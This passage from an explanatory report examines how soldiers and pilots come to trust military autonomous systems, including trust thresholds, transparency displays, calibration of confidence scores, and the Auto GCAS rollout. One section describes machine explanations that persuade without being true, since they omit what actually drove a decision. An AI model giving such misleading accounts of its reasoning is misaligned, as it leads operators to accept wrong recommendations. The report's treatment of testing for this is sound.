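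One explanation is that people can plan around a fault they recognise. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study of professional dancers whose trust in an unpredictable robot grew as they became skilled at anticipating its movements. Soldiers who know that the vehicle misses mines in wet clay can bring a hand-held detector. Their trust may rise because they have learned when not to rely on the vehicle, even though the vehicle itself has not improved.

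People may also get used to errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe dipped when it first made mistakes, then almost returned to its starting level although the mistakes continued. The cause of the recovery was unclear, but it matters for a squad because a leader who has learned where the vehicle fails will reject more of its wrong signals than one who has stopped worrying and accepts them.

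### When the threshold rises above trust

Operators sometimes take control from a machine that they trust as much as before, because the situation has changed and they now need to trust it more to leave it in charge. In the IMPACTS homeostasis model, which Ming Hou of Canada's defence research agency developed with colleagues, this required level of trust is the trust threshold, and people take over when it exceeds their actual trust.

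The stakes could determine how much trust an operator needs before leaving a machine in charge. Suppose that taking over always works but causes a loss of 1 unit in effort and delay, while a machine failure causes a loss of *H* units. If the operator trusts the machine to succeed with probability *t*, the expected loss from leaving it in charge is (1 − *t*)*H*, which is less than 1 when *t* is above 1 − 1/*H*. This threshold is 0.75 if a failure is 4 times as bad as taking over, and 0.95 if it is 20 times as bad. An operator whose trust is 0.86 would leave the machine in charge in the first case and take over in the second, without having learned anything new about it.

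*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* points out that a team with too little trust for a task can also give people more control over the robot, so that the task requires less trust. For commanders, this may be better than persuading soldiers to trust a machine beyond its ability.

*IMPACTS* is named after seven qualities that Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) wanted autonomous systems to have: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. The homeostasis version, named after the way a body keeps its temperature steady, adds a control loop. *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) describes a system that would estimate both how much the operator trusts the machine and how much trust the machine deserves. If the two differed too much, the machine would respond. For example, a robot that had lost its GPS signal might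 explain why it was late and suggest manual control.

This loop depends on two difficult estimates. The operator's trust is hard to measure during a mission, and the estimate of how much trust the machine deserves relies partly on the machine's assessment of itself. That assessment will be least useful when the machine fails without detecting the failure, as when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. As of 2024, Hou had yet to build and test a prototype. Experts had praised a decision aid based on the seven qualities after using it in a large military exercise, but the exercise did not test the loop.

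### Trust during a flight

The threshold model helps describe trials of a small aircraft in Canada. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The two-seat aircraft could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a pilot either on board or at a ground station. Two test pilots and three engineers described how their trust and thresholds had changed.

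| Phase | Trust threshold | Trust and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low, because speeds and risks were low | Trust was steady, but pilots sometimes took over because the software drove too gently for them |
| Take-off | Rose with speed, vibration, workload and wind, then fell at a safe height | Pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software; a sudden nose-down movement reduced trust even when it was safe |
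| Cruise | Fairly stable | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots |
| Landing | Rose fastest and reached its highest level | The crew demanded more precise flying near the ground; trust and threshold returned to taxi levels once the aircraft was off the runway |

During taxi, an impatient pilot took control from software that was working as designed, as engineers watching the same run saw. Wang and colleagues represent the takeover as a rise in the threshold.

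There was also an exception during cruise, in some tests where the crew had to rock the aircraft repeatedly to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software did, although they knew the software had finer control. More good data about the software would probably not have changed this, because their discomfort did not come from the data.

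The evidence from the 200 flight hours is limited because nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five crew members rated it afterwards while watching cockpit videos and flight data, and they could take into account when the pilot had disengaged the software. The results cannot confirm that people take over when the threshold exceeds trust, because the takeovers helped to determine the ratings. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, the company that developed the software, and Hou helped to create the model. A stronger test would be to have pilots rate both trust and the threshold before each phase, and then check whether the ratings predicted takeovers.

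### Goodwill and inertia

Crews who fly together for years also build up a relationship, which a count of successes may not capture. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that people and robots accumulate "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with each positive act and shrinks with each negative one. The idea comes partly from research on couples, in which a surplus of positive over negative behaviour was associated with better outcomes. For robots, it is a theory, and the paper lists propositions to test.

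Unlike Guo and Yang's record, goodwill can grow through a status report, an apology or a polite exchange that shows nothing about the robot's ability. De Visser and colleagues expect teams with little goodwill to rely on formal agreements about who does what, and teams with plenty to work more informally. Informality could be risky around weapons, since a crew that likes its robot may stop making checks that are still necessary.

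Both theories predict that a failure will damage trust less after a good history, but they disagree about what happens after a bad one. In Guo and Yang's model, a long bad record makes trust hard to move in either direction. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 120, trust is 0.143, and another failure lowers it only to 0.140. De Visser and colleagues, however, expect even small violations to upset a relationship that has gone badly. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues agree with Guo and Yang, proposing in *Human Autonomy Teaming* that trust has inertia, so that both well-founded trust and distrust become harder to change the longer they last.

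Researchers could test this disagreement with two groups that start at the same low level of trust, one using a machine with a long record of failures and the other using a machine with a short one. After one more failure, Guo and Yang would expect the long-record group to react less than the other group, while de Visser and colleagues would expect it to react more.

### Simulated operators

Kalluri's simulation from March 2026 gives a different picture of how experience affects trust. It put five simulated people to work with five simulated robots for about 33 hours of simulated time. Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times. Three of the scenarios show how strongly the outcome depended on the starting point:

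| Scenario | Robot reliability setting | Starting trust (0–100) | Final trust (0–100) | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 51% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 64% |
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33% |

The simulated people trusted the worst robots most and the best robots least. If real operators behaved like this, a favorable briefing about a bad machine could make them overtrust it through hundreds of failures.

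These figures come from rules that Kalluri wrote, not from real people. Under those rules, failures count for more than successes, but trust gained over a whole run still exceeds trust lost. Kalluri compared the effects of eight factors with results from real studies, and only four fell within the expected range. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used real people, final trust after only 40 trials was higher when the aid was more reliable. Guo and Yang's model also differs from the simulation. Even if failures weighed no more than successes, it predicts that trust in a robot that succeeds 40 percent of the time would settle at 0.40, whatever the starting point.

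Kalluri suggests that transparency and communication let the low-trust team do well. But that team also had the most reliable robots, and reliability accounted for 93 percent of the variation in task success when Kalluri varied it alone. The simulation is more useful for raising questions, such as how long real crews take to abandon a mistaken first impression.

### When old experience stops being evidence

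Guo and Yang's model and Kalluri's simulation both assume that a machine's ability stays the same. But military software changes with each update, and some machines learn as they work. The Canadian flight tests included work to tune the aircraft's controls, so some of the trust pilots built up in 2021 was in software that flew differently by 2023. Hou and colleagues list six barriers to trust in autonomous systems, one of which is people's poor understanding of how to design machines that keep learning.

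A long record keeps one unlucky miss from lowering trust much, but it also makes trust slow to fall when the machine develops a real fault. The leader who has seen the vehicle find 118 mines and miss six has a trust of 0.86. Suppose an update then damages the sensor, so that it finds only 60 percent of mines in sand. With the same weights as before, the leader's trust would not fall to 0.60 until the vehicle had met about 75 more mines and missed about 30 of them. The trust of a newcomer who had seen only ten finds would fall to 0.60 after about eight mines.

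After the update, the leader can discount old experience by shrinking both totals to a tenth of their size, so *a* falls from 120 to 12 and *b* from 20 to 2. Trust stays at 0.86, but it now changes as quickly as the newcomer's. This treats the old record as a reasonable first guess about the new version.

How much a squad should discount its past experience after an update depends on what changed. If engineers replaced the radio, the squad's experience of the mine sensor still holds. If they retrained the sensor, its record is out of date, but the vehicle will probably still halt before culverts. If they changed the planner's safety weight *w*, past route choices are a poor guide to future ones, but the detection rate is unaffected. Squads therefore need to know what each update changed and to keep a separate record for each function.

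A machine that learns continuously has no single update day when the leader can discount past experience. The leader could instead keep 95 percent of each total before adding each new result, so that older experience gradually counts for less. But trust would then never become very firm. If the vehicle still finds 95 percent of mines, a single miss would typically lower trust by about 0.11, even after years of service, compared with 0.02 for the leader who kept the whole record of 124 mines.

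Experience can also become outdated when a machine stays the same but its task changes. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 came from engagements with ballistic missiles, which were poor evidence of how well the system could tell friendly aircraft from enemy weapons in 2003.

Updates can also make operators' skills obsolete. Suppose a squad has learned to check wet clay with a detector because its vehicle misses mines there. An update that improves the vehicle's sensor in clay but makes it worse in gravel may put the squad in more danger, even if the vehicle finds more mines overall, because it might miss mines in places where the soldiers have stopped checking.

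Improvements can go unnoticed for even longer. Suppose the leader has watched the vehicle find 60 percent of 124 mines in clay, and engineers then raise its detection rate there to 95 percent. If the leader keeps the whole record, the vehicle would have to encounter more than 200 further mines before trust reached 0.60. A leader who searches clay by hand would see none of those results, so the unit would have to arrange new practice lanes for the leader to learn of the improvement.

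## Choosing what the machine should show its operator

A squad leader can learn on a practice lane that the resupply vehicle's sensor has improved in clay, but this is slow. The vehicle could also display its detection rate for the soil it is crossing. Transparency is what a machine lets its operator know about its aims, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Designers have to choose what to show, when and to whom. A squad leader about to step onto a track needs different information from the engineer who will retrain the sensor next month.

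Showing the operator nothing is sometimes the right choice. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) compares two automatic systems that act without informing the operator. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car without involving the driver, and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing took the same approach with software on the 737 MAX airliner that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company assumed that pilots would never need to intervene, and left the software out of their manual. On two flights faulty sensors triggered the software, and both aircraft crashed while the crews tried to counteract it, with no sign from the system of what it was doing.

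### Three levels of transparency

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues divided the information a machine can offer into three levels, described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). Level 1 covers the machine's current state, aims and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the results it expects, how likely they are and how uncertain the forecast is. The levels are independent, so a machine can display a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

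Suppose a drone is searching a valley for enemy radars and proposes a change of route. With invented figures, its display might contain the following:

| Level | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Aims and actions | Searching valley for radars, 60 percent complete. Proposed change: leave the valley at the dam and continue along the north ridge. Reply needed within 40 seconds. |
| 2. Reasoning | Possible radar signal 12 km ahead. Avoiding detection ranks above finishing on time. Staying low in the valley ruled out because of cloud. |
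| 3. Expected results and uncertainty | Search ends 6 minutes late and covers 85 percent of the valley floor instead of 95. Chance of detection 10 percent on the ridge, 30 percent in the valley. Only one sensor picked up the signal, for 4 seconds. |

Level 2 is useful here if the pilot has information that the drone lacks. For example, another aircraft may have destroyed that radar an hour ago. A pilot who sees the reason for the detour can tell the drone to ignore the signal and carry on up the valley. With level 1 alone, the pilot might accept the detour without realising that the news about the radar mattered.

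Designers interpret the levels differently. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of information assigned to different levels in different experiments, and sometimes within a single display. Two studies of "level 2" may therefore have tested different things.

### Experiments with several uncrewed vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did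 not. Skraaning and colleagues caution that the effect on trust appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

A similar experiment used a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while following the robot's progress on four versions of its display. They trusted the robot most, and predicted its next state better, when the display covered all three levels, and their workload did not change. The effects were small, and the choice of display accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust. Showing the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings brought no further benefit.

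These results do not show whether transparency helps people catch a machine's mistakes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measures separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions. In each mission, an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice, which was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed which conditions, such as rain, the aid had factored in and how it had scored each vehicle.

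With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the display exposed the aid's errors. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the aid's graph, so students could have caught the error by comparing the two. Overall, the fuller display made them more inclined to agree with the aid. An air defence display with the same effect would let fewer missiles through but would not reduce the number of friendly aircraft shot down.

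Related experiments found other limits:

- People chose less accurately when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Transparency helped, but it did not offset the harm done by time pressure (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*).
- Transparency made people check the advice less often and decide sooner, without making their decisions more accurate, in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023).
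- Some people received a prompt to slow down and check the display whenever their trust seemed misplaced. The prompts did not improve their decisions, according to *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*.
- Extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it, as *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports.

The drop in checking is the most worrying of these for a military user. Checking less saves time when the advice is right, but checking is how an operator discovers that the advice is wrong.

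### Control rooms and cockpits

Evidence from professional operators is more mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, displays showed what the automatic controls on individual parts of the plant were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the crews did not perform better. A drone that plans its own search is more like the third case. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 control-room experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

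Other results are more favourable to transparency. A review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that transparency tended to be beneficial. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with 34 ship navigators in which transparency affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

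*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that appears to count against transparency. Twenty-four US Army aviators did the same kind of four-task exercise that Ranes used. Automation took over a task, or offered to, when the system estimated that an aviator was overloaded. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed that estimate and the thresholds that triggered the automation. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and they found no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). They advise the Army to leave such information off the display during demanding flying and to offer it on request.

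However, several of the averages they report point the other way:

| Measure | With the panel | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Predicting what would happen next (0–1) | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Understanding the current situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.0 | 61.4 |

Only understanding was clearly worse with the panel. The team had reversed the sign of its performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and the discrepancy may have arisen because it then misread them. Unless the team resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots. Its result on control is easier to accept. Pilots who could refuse an offer of automation spent less time watching the tasks they had handed over, which the team took as a sign of trust.

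### More trust, less trust and better calibration

Transparency, which designers often hope will "improve trust", can raise operators' trust, lower it by revealing the machine's weaknesses, or make it better calibrated without changing its average level.

The resupply vehicle, with its detection rates of 95 percent in sand and 60 percent in clay, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a leader who spends equal time in both expects it to find 78 percent everywhere, and the army is considering three displays. The leader's responses here are invented:

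| Display | Expected in sand | Expected in clay | Average expectation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% | 78% | 17.5 points |
| Pictures of every mine found | 90% | 90% | 90% | 17.5 points |
| List of every mine missed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 17.5 points |
| Detection rate for the present soil | 94% | 62% | 78% | 1.5 points |

The pictures raise trust and the list lowers it, but neither makes the leader's judgement more accurate on average. The soil display makes that judgement far more accurate, but a survey of average trust would show no effect.

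Most transparency experiments report average trust, which is not enough to distinguish these outcomes. The students in the 2024 experiment trusted the aid more with the fuller display, although the aid was right 75 percent of the time with either display. Without knowing how reliable they thought the aid was, nobody can say whether their trust moved toward the right level or past it.

Information about uncertainty is especially easy to misjudge from operators' ratings alone, and a designer who relies on them might remove it even when it helps. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding it did not increase operators' trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better with it, although it seemed to make the interface less usable.

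### Explanations that persuade without being true

Operators may trust a machine more because of a wrong explanation. If the drone gives an equally convincing reason for every route it proposes, the reasons don't help the pilot tell good routes from bad ones. They can still make the pilot more likely to agree, and every bad route the pilot accepts as a result is a case of overtrust.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Some learned systems are too complex to inspect, so engineers add separate software that produces a simplified explanation after the system has made its choice. That explanation may leave out what drove the decision. In the 2024 experiment, the display showed the aid's real calculation, including its mistakes. If a simplified explanation had hidden the missing rain, the students could not have noticed it.

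Testers can check an explanation by changing the cause it names. If the drone's display lists a radar signal as the reason for a detour, they can rerun the flight in simulation without the signal. If the drone still proposes the same detour, the signal was not the deciding reason. Testers should also count how often pilots accept bad routes with and without the explanation. Asking pilots whether they found it helpful would reward persuasive explanations whether or not they were true.

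People can also feel that they understand a machine when they do not. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people saw only how confident a robot was, yet felt they understood how it made decisions.

### Testing a confidence display

Wolff's own experiment shows that a confidence display can be accurate on average but useless for judging individual recommendations. Sixty-six university volunteers searched a virtual disaster site with a robot that recommended medical help for each victim. The robot was right 70 percent of the time, and the confidence it displayed also averaged 70 percent. But Wolff had randomised the figure for each victim, so recommendations shown with high confidence were no more likely to be right. Volunteers still trusted the robot more when they saw the figures, though there was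 no clear effect on how often they followed its advice. The figures always appeared in the second of two missions, so practice may explain some of the rise in trust.

A confidence display therefore needs testing at each value it shows. Of the cases marked 80 percent sure, about 80 percent should prove right. Suppose a drone identifies 400 vehicles in a trial:

| Confidence displayed | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
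|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 80% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 95% | 200 | 188 | 94% |

The drone is right in only 64 of the 100 cases marked 80 percent, hardly more often than in those marked 60. Testers could miss this if they checked only the overall figures, which are close: the display averages 82.5 percent confidence and the drone is right 78 percent of the time. If the display were accurate, the drone would usually get between 72 and 88 of those 100 cases right, so 64 is too low to put down to chance. With only 20 cases, the drone could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right even if the display were accurate, so testers would probably miss the fault. They should also repeat the test in each kind of weather and terrain, because errors in one can cancel errors in another.

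A drone's confidence scores may be accurate but still useless to its operator. A drone that is right 75 percent of the time could report 75 percent confidence in every identification. The scores would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help the operator tell correct identifications from wrong ones.

The numbers also have to fall on different sides of a decision. Suppose an air defence operator has no time to check a label. If *F* is again the cost of firing at a friendly aircraft and *M* the cost of missing a missile, firing does less expected harm when the chance that the track is a missile exceeds

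*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50 percent, and the operator should fire whether the display reads 60 or 90 percent. If friendly fire is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 percent, so the operator should fire at 90 percent and hold fire at 60 percent.

Studies of confidence displays may disagree partly because low-confidence advice was more accurate in some than in others. Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent). When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. Even the less confident advice was right more often than not. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had better results with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their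 aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could gain simply by rejecting it.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested misleading confidence scores in simulated combat. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed a confidence score for each radar track. Under the rules, participants had to treat any track scoring above 80 percent as a real target rather than a decoy. They could also open each aircraft's sensor data to check the score.

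In missions with mostly misleading scores, participants identified fewer tracks correctly, even though they could check. Their trust averaged 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in missions with mostly good scores. That drop was appropriate, but it depended on participants getting reports of whether each decision had been right. A pilot in a real war may not learn for days that a target was a decoy. Scielzo and Lin also found that scores early in a mission set the level of trust for the rest of it, although their text and design table are inconsistent about which missions contained which errors.

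### Too much data for one pilot

The US Air Force has ordered two designs of uncrewed wingman into production, and F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports the speech and notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter.

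If each drone proposes a change every two minutes and the pilot needs ten seconds to read all three levels and reply, four drones would take up a third of the pilot's time. Eight would take up two thirds, leaving only a third for flying the aircraft and looking for the enemy. If the pilot could handle each proposal in three seconds, eight drones would take up a fifth of the pilot's time.

Cropsey's statement was a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the studies that found no increase in workload do little to refute it. The students in the 2024 experiment dealt with one recommendation at a time and had no other tasks. Fighter pilots will have less time and more tasks, and the experiment with 12-second decisions suggests that a fuller display will not compensate for having less time.

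Cropsey wants controlling the drones to be like using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate. The comparison works for information the pilot would never act on. But the 737 MAX software was also simple for pilots until its sensor failed, so a simple display still has to show the faults a pilot would need to correct.

### What to show and what can wait

The best way to choose is to ask which decision each item of information would change. If the pilot would do the same thing whatever the item showed, it does not belong on the display during the mission. For the drone in the valley, the choices might look like this:

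| Information | Decision it could change | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed route and time left to reply | Whether to accept | At once |
| Main reason for the change | Whether to overrule it, if the pilot knows the radar is gone | At once, in one line |
| Chance of detection on each route | Whether the detour is worth the delay | At once, if the routes differ enough to matter |
| Sensor failure | Whether to trust the drone's reports at all | At once, even if the pilot has not asked |
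| Raw sensor data | Whether to believe a doubtful signal | On request |
| Changes in the latest software update | Which tasks to give the drone | Before take-off |
| Full list of rejected routes | None in flight; how engineers adjust the planner | Debrief |

People other than the pilot need different parts of the drone's record. A commander deciding whether to send the drone again needs its success rate in similar valleys, and an engineer needs the routes it rejected. The drone should store all of this even if the pilot never sees it, because investigators cannot reconstruct a decision without the data.

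Showing information only when pilots request it saves space, but pilots must know when to ask. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose their level of transparency used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed level. An item should therefore appear without a request if missing it could be disastrous and the pilot would have no reason to look for it.

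Testers should then try the display on ordinary pilots under a full workload, removing one item at a time to see whether decisions get worse. The detection figures, for example, can move to the debrief if pilots reject the same bad routes without them. But if pilots start accepting routes past a live radar, the figures should stay on the screen, even if pilots complain about the clutter.

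## Introducing a system to the people who will use it

Training can teach pilots what a drone's sensor warning means, so that they don't have to work it out while flying the aircraft in combat. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue that armed forces should teach operators a system's limits as well as its capabilities, and phase it in through training before fully certifying it. They give the 737 MAX as a cautionary example. Boeing trusted its new software partly because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable.

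### From briefing to full use

An army could introduce the resupply vehicle to its squads in four steps. Instructors can check after each one whether it has worked.

| Step | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain limits before first use | Detection rate in each soil | The rules it should follow, such as halting at culverts | How much delay its planner accepts to make soldiers safer | Leaders expect the same detection rate in sand and clay |
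| 2. Meet failures in simulation | What a missed mine or a false alarm looks like | What it does when it is late or loses contact | Which road it picks when the fast one is dangerous | Leaders still follow wrong signals they could have caught |
| 3. Exercise with the real vehicle and practice mines | Whether it detects as well in local soil as in tests | Whether its logs show it keeping the rules | Whether its choices match the briefing | Leaders' estimates stay wrong, or nothing went wrong for them to learn from |
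| 4. Widen its authority as evidence grows | Whether it copes with harder ground | Whether it stays within its new permissions | Whether its priorities still suit the mission | Commanders add permissions without new evidence, or squads drop checks they still need |

A briefing should connect each limit to an action. "The vehicle misses four mines in ten in wet clay, so send someone ahead with a detector" is more useful to a leader than "the vehicle performs less well in clay". Soldiers also need to know that people can take more risks when technology protects them. Christianson and colleagues cite drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front, and argue that people who know about this tendency are better at correcting it.

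Simulation is most useful for failures that soldiers would rarely see otherwise. The vehicle finds 95 percent of mines in sand, so a squad that watches it meet ten mines there has a 60 percent chance of seeing no misses. The squad would need to watch it meet 59 mines to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. A simulator can show the squad twenty misses in a morning, but instructors need to explain how rare misses are in real use. A simulator can also only show failures that its programmers know about.

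The third step can reveal the other steps if the squad and its instructors discuss what happened. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* quotes a speaker, Jbeily, who stresses the thorough debrief, in which pilots can ask a teammate "why did you do this". Soldiers can look for similar answers in the vehicle's stored record.

A military unit can also start with a less dangerous task. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing eventually wants electronic warfare systems that adjust themselves to new threats almost immediately. Christianson and colleagues report that the wing is first using machine learning to help engineers reprogram aircraft software, which can take several years.

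One month without a skipped halt is not enough evidence to give the vehicle more authority. Suppose a commander will let it lead without a soldier watching it at culverts if it skips fewer than one halt in 100. If it makes all 30 halts in a month, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. It would have to make about 300 halts in a row for the commander to be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard.

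### A machine that takes the controls

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft is working properly but the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high g-forces. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious, and they also gave false alarms.

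Niedober et al. (2014) describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its three design principles in order of priority:

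1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's main job comes last in the order of priorities. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so if it kept interrupting their attacks, they might fly without its protection. The order is also relevant to integrity and benevolence, because the system follows a rule that pilots accept and takes their goals into account. In an interview for Air University, Lyons contrasted Auto GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens, which annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent with its users".

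To avoid interrupting pilots, the designers had to find out how late a pilot would normally pull up. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and recovered at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a 2014 paper by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that Auto GCAS therefore acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. At 900 km/h, an aircraft flies about 375 metres in that time. Pilots said that the system acted no sooner than they would have.

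The researchers interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrows called chevrons, which move toward each other on the head-up display as a collision approaches, helped them anticipate when the system would act.

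Many of these pilots had begun to trust Auto GCAS before flying with it, because they thought highly of the engineers and managers behind it. The pilots knew those people and had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years. Pilots in ordinary squadrons would have to rely on what others told them about the system.

Auto GCAS also had opponents. Koltai and colleagues found that some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Its supporters therefore promoted it as an improvement in combat as well as safety. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, uses the system's long-delayed introduction as an example of distrust leading to deaths.

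### Three years with F-16 squadrons

The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on F-16s in autumn 2014. From 2015 to 2018 its research laboratory surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report on the first year, and Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises all three:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
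|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied widely; moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high among all groups |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Reasons for trust | Test pilots' reputation, an early save, helpful chevrons | Performance, stories of saves, a video of one | Well-known saves, obvious benefits, a system pilots understood |
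| Reasons for doubt | Early errors, poor knowledge of the system | A new kind of nuisance activation | The same nuisance, with a fix on the way |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and units had different policies. Some pilots flew with it switched off, or turned it off when flying in formation or inspecting one another's aircraft for battle damage. Both good and bad stories about the system circulated. The early errors left pilots uncertain, and Lyons found that the important factor was access to technical information about the causes.

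Wright-Patterson AFB reports that Auto GCAS had already kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria, so pilots had one real save to talk about. But Lyons says the tipping point came in the second year, when pilots saw a video of the system saving a student. By the third year the recording was "kind of legendary".

A recorded save is good evidence that the system can work in a real emergency, but much weaker evidence of how often it works, because failed saves are less likely to appear in popular videos. It also doesn't show how often the system interrupts a pilot who is in no danger. Squadrons therefore need to show failures and nuisance activations too, with the number of flights over which they happened.

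About two thirds of the pilots surveyed in the third year had never experienced an activation, yet trust was very high. Many had still felt the recovery, because instructors had told pilots to practise with PARS, a function that lets a pilot trigger an automatic recovery on purpose. This is a good example of the third step, because pilots experienced the real manoeuvre at a moment they chose. Pilots could not learn from this practice whether the system would activate at the right moment by itself, although the chevrons gave them some idea of that on ordinary flights.

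The nuisance activations damaged trust less than pilots had feared. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a pilot who expected that a single mistake would make pilots switch the system off, but trust rose through the second and third years even though these activations continued. By then pilots understood the problem and could predict it, had some control over the system, and knew that engineers were working on a correction. The researchers had passed pilots' complaints to those engineers, so pilots could see their objections lead to changes in the system.

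These results cannot show how much the video contributed. In the same period, pilots gained experience, PARS practice became routine, Auto GCAS entered the training curriculum and engineers improved the system. There was no comparison squadron that went without the video. The number of respondents also fell each year, and if pilots who trusted the system less were also less likely to respond, the later surveys would overstate the rise in trust.

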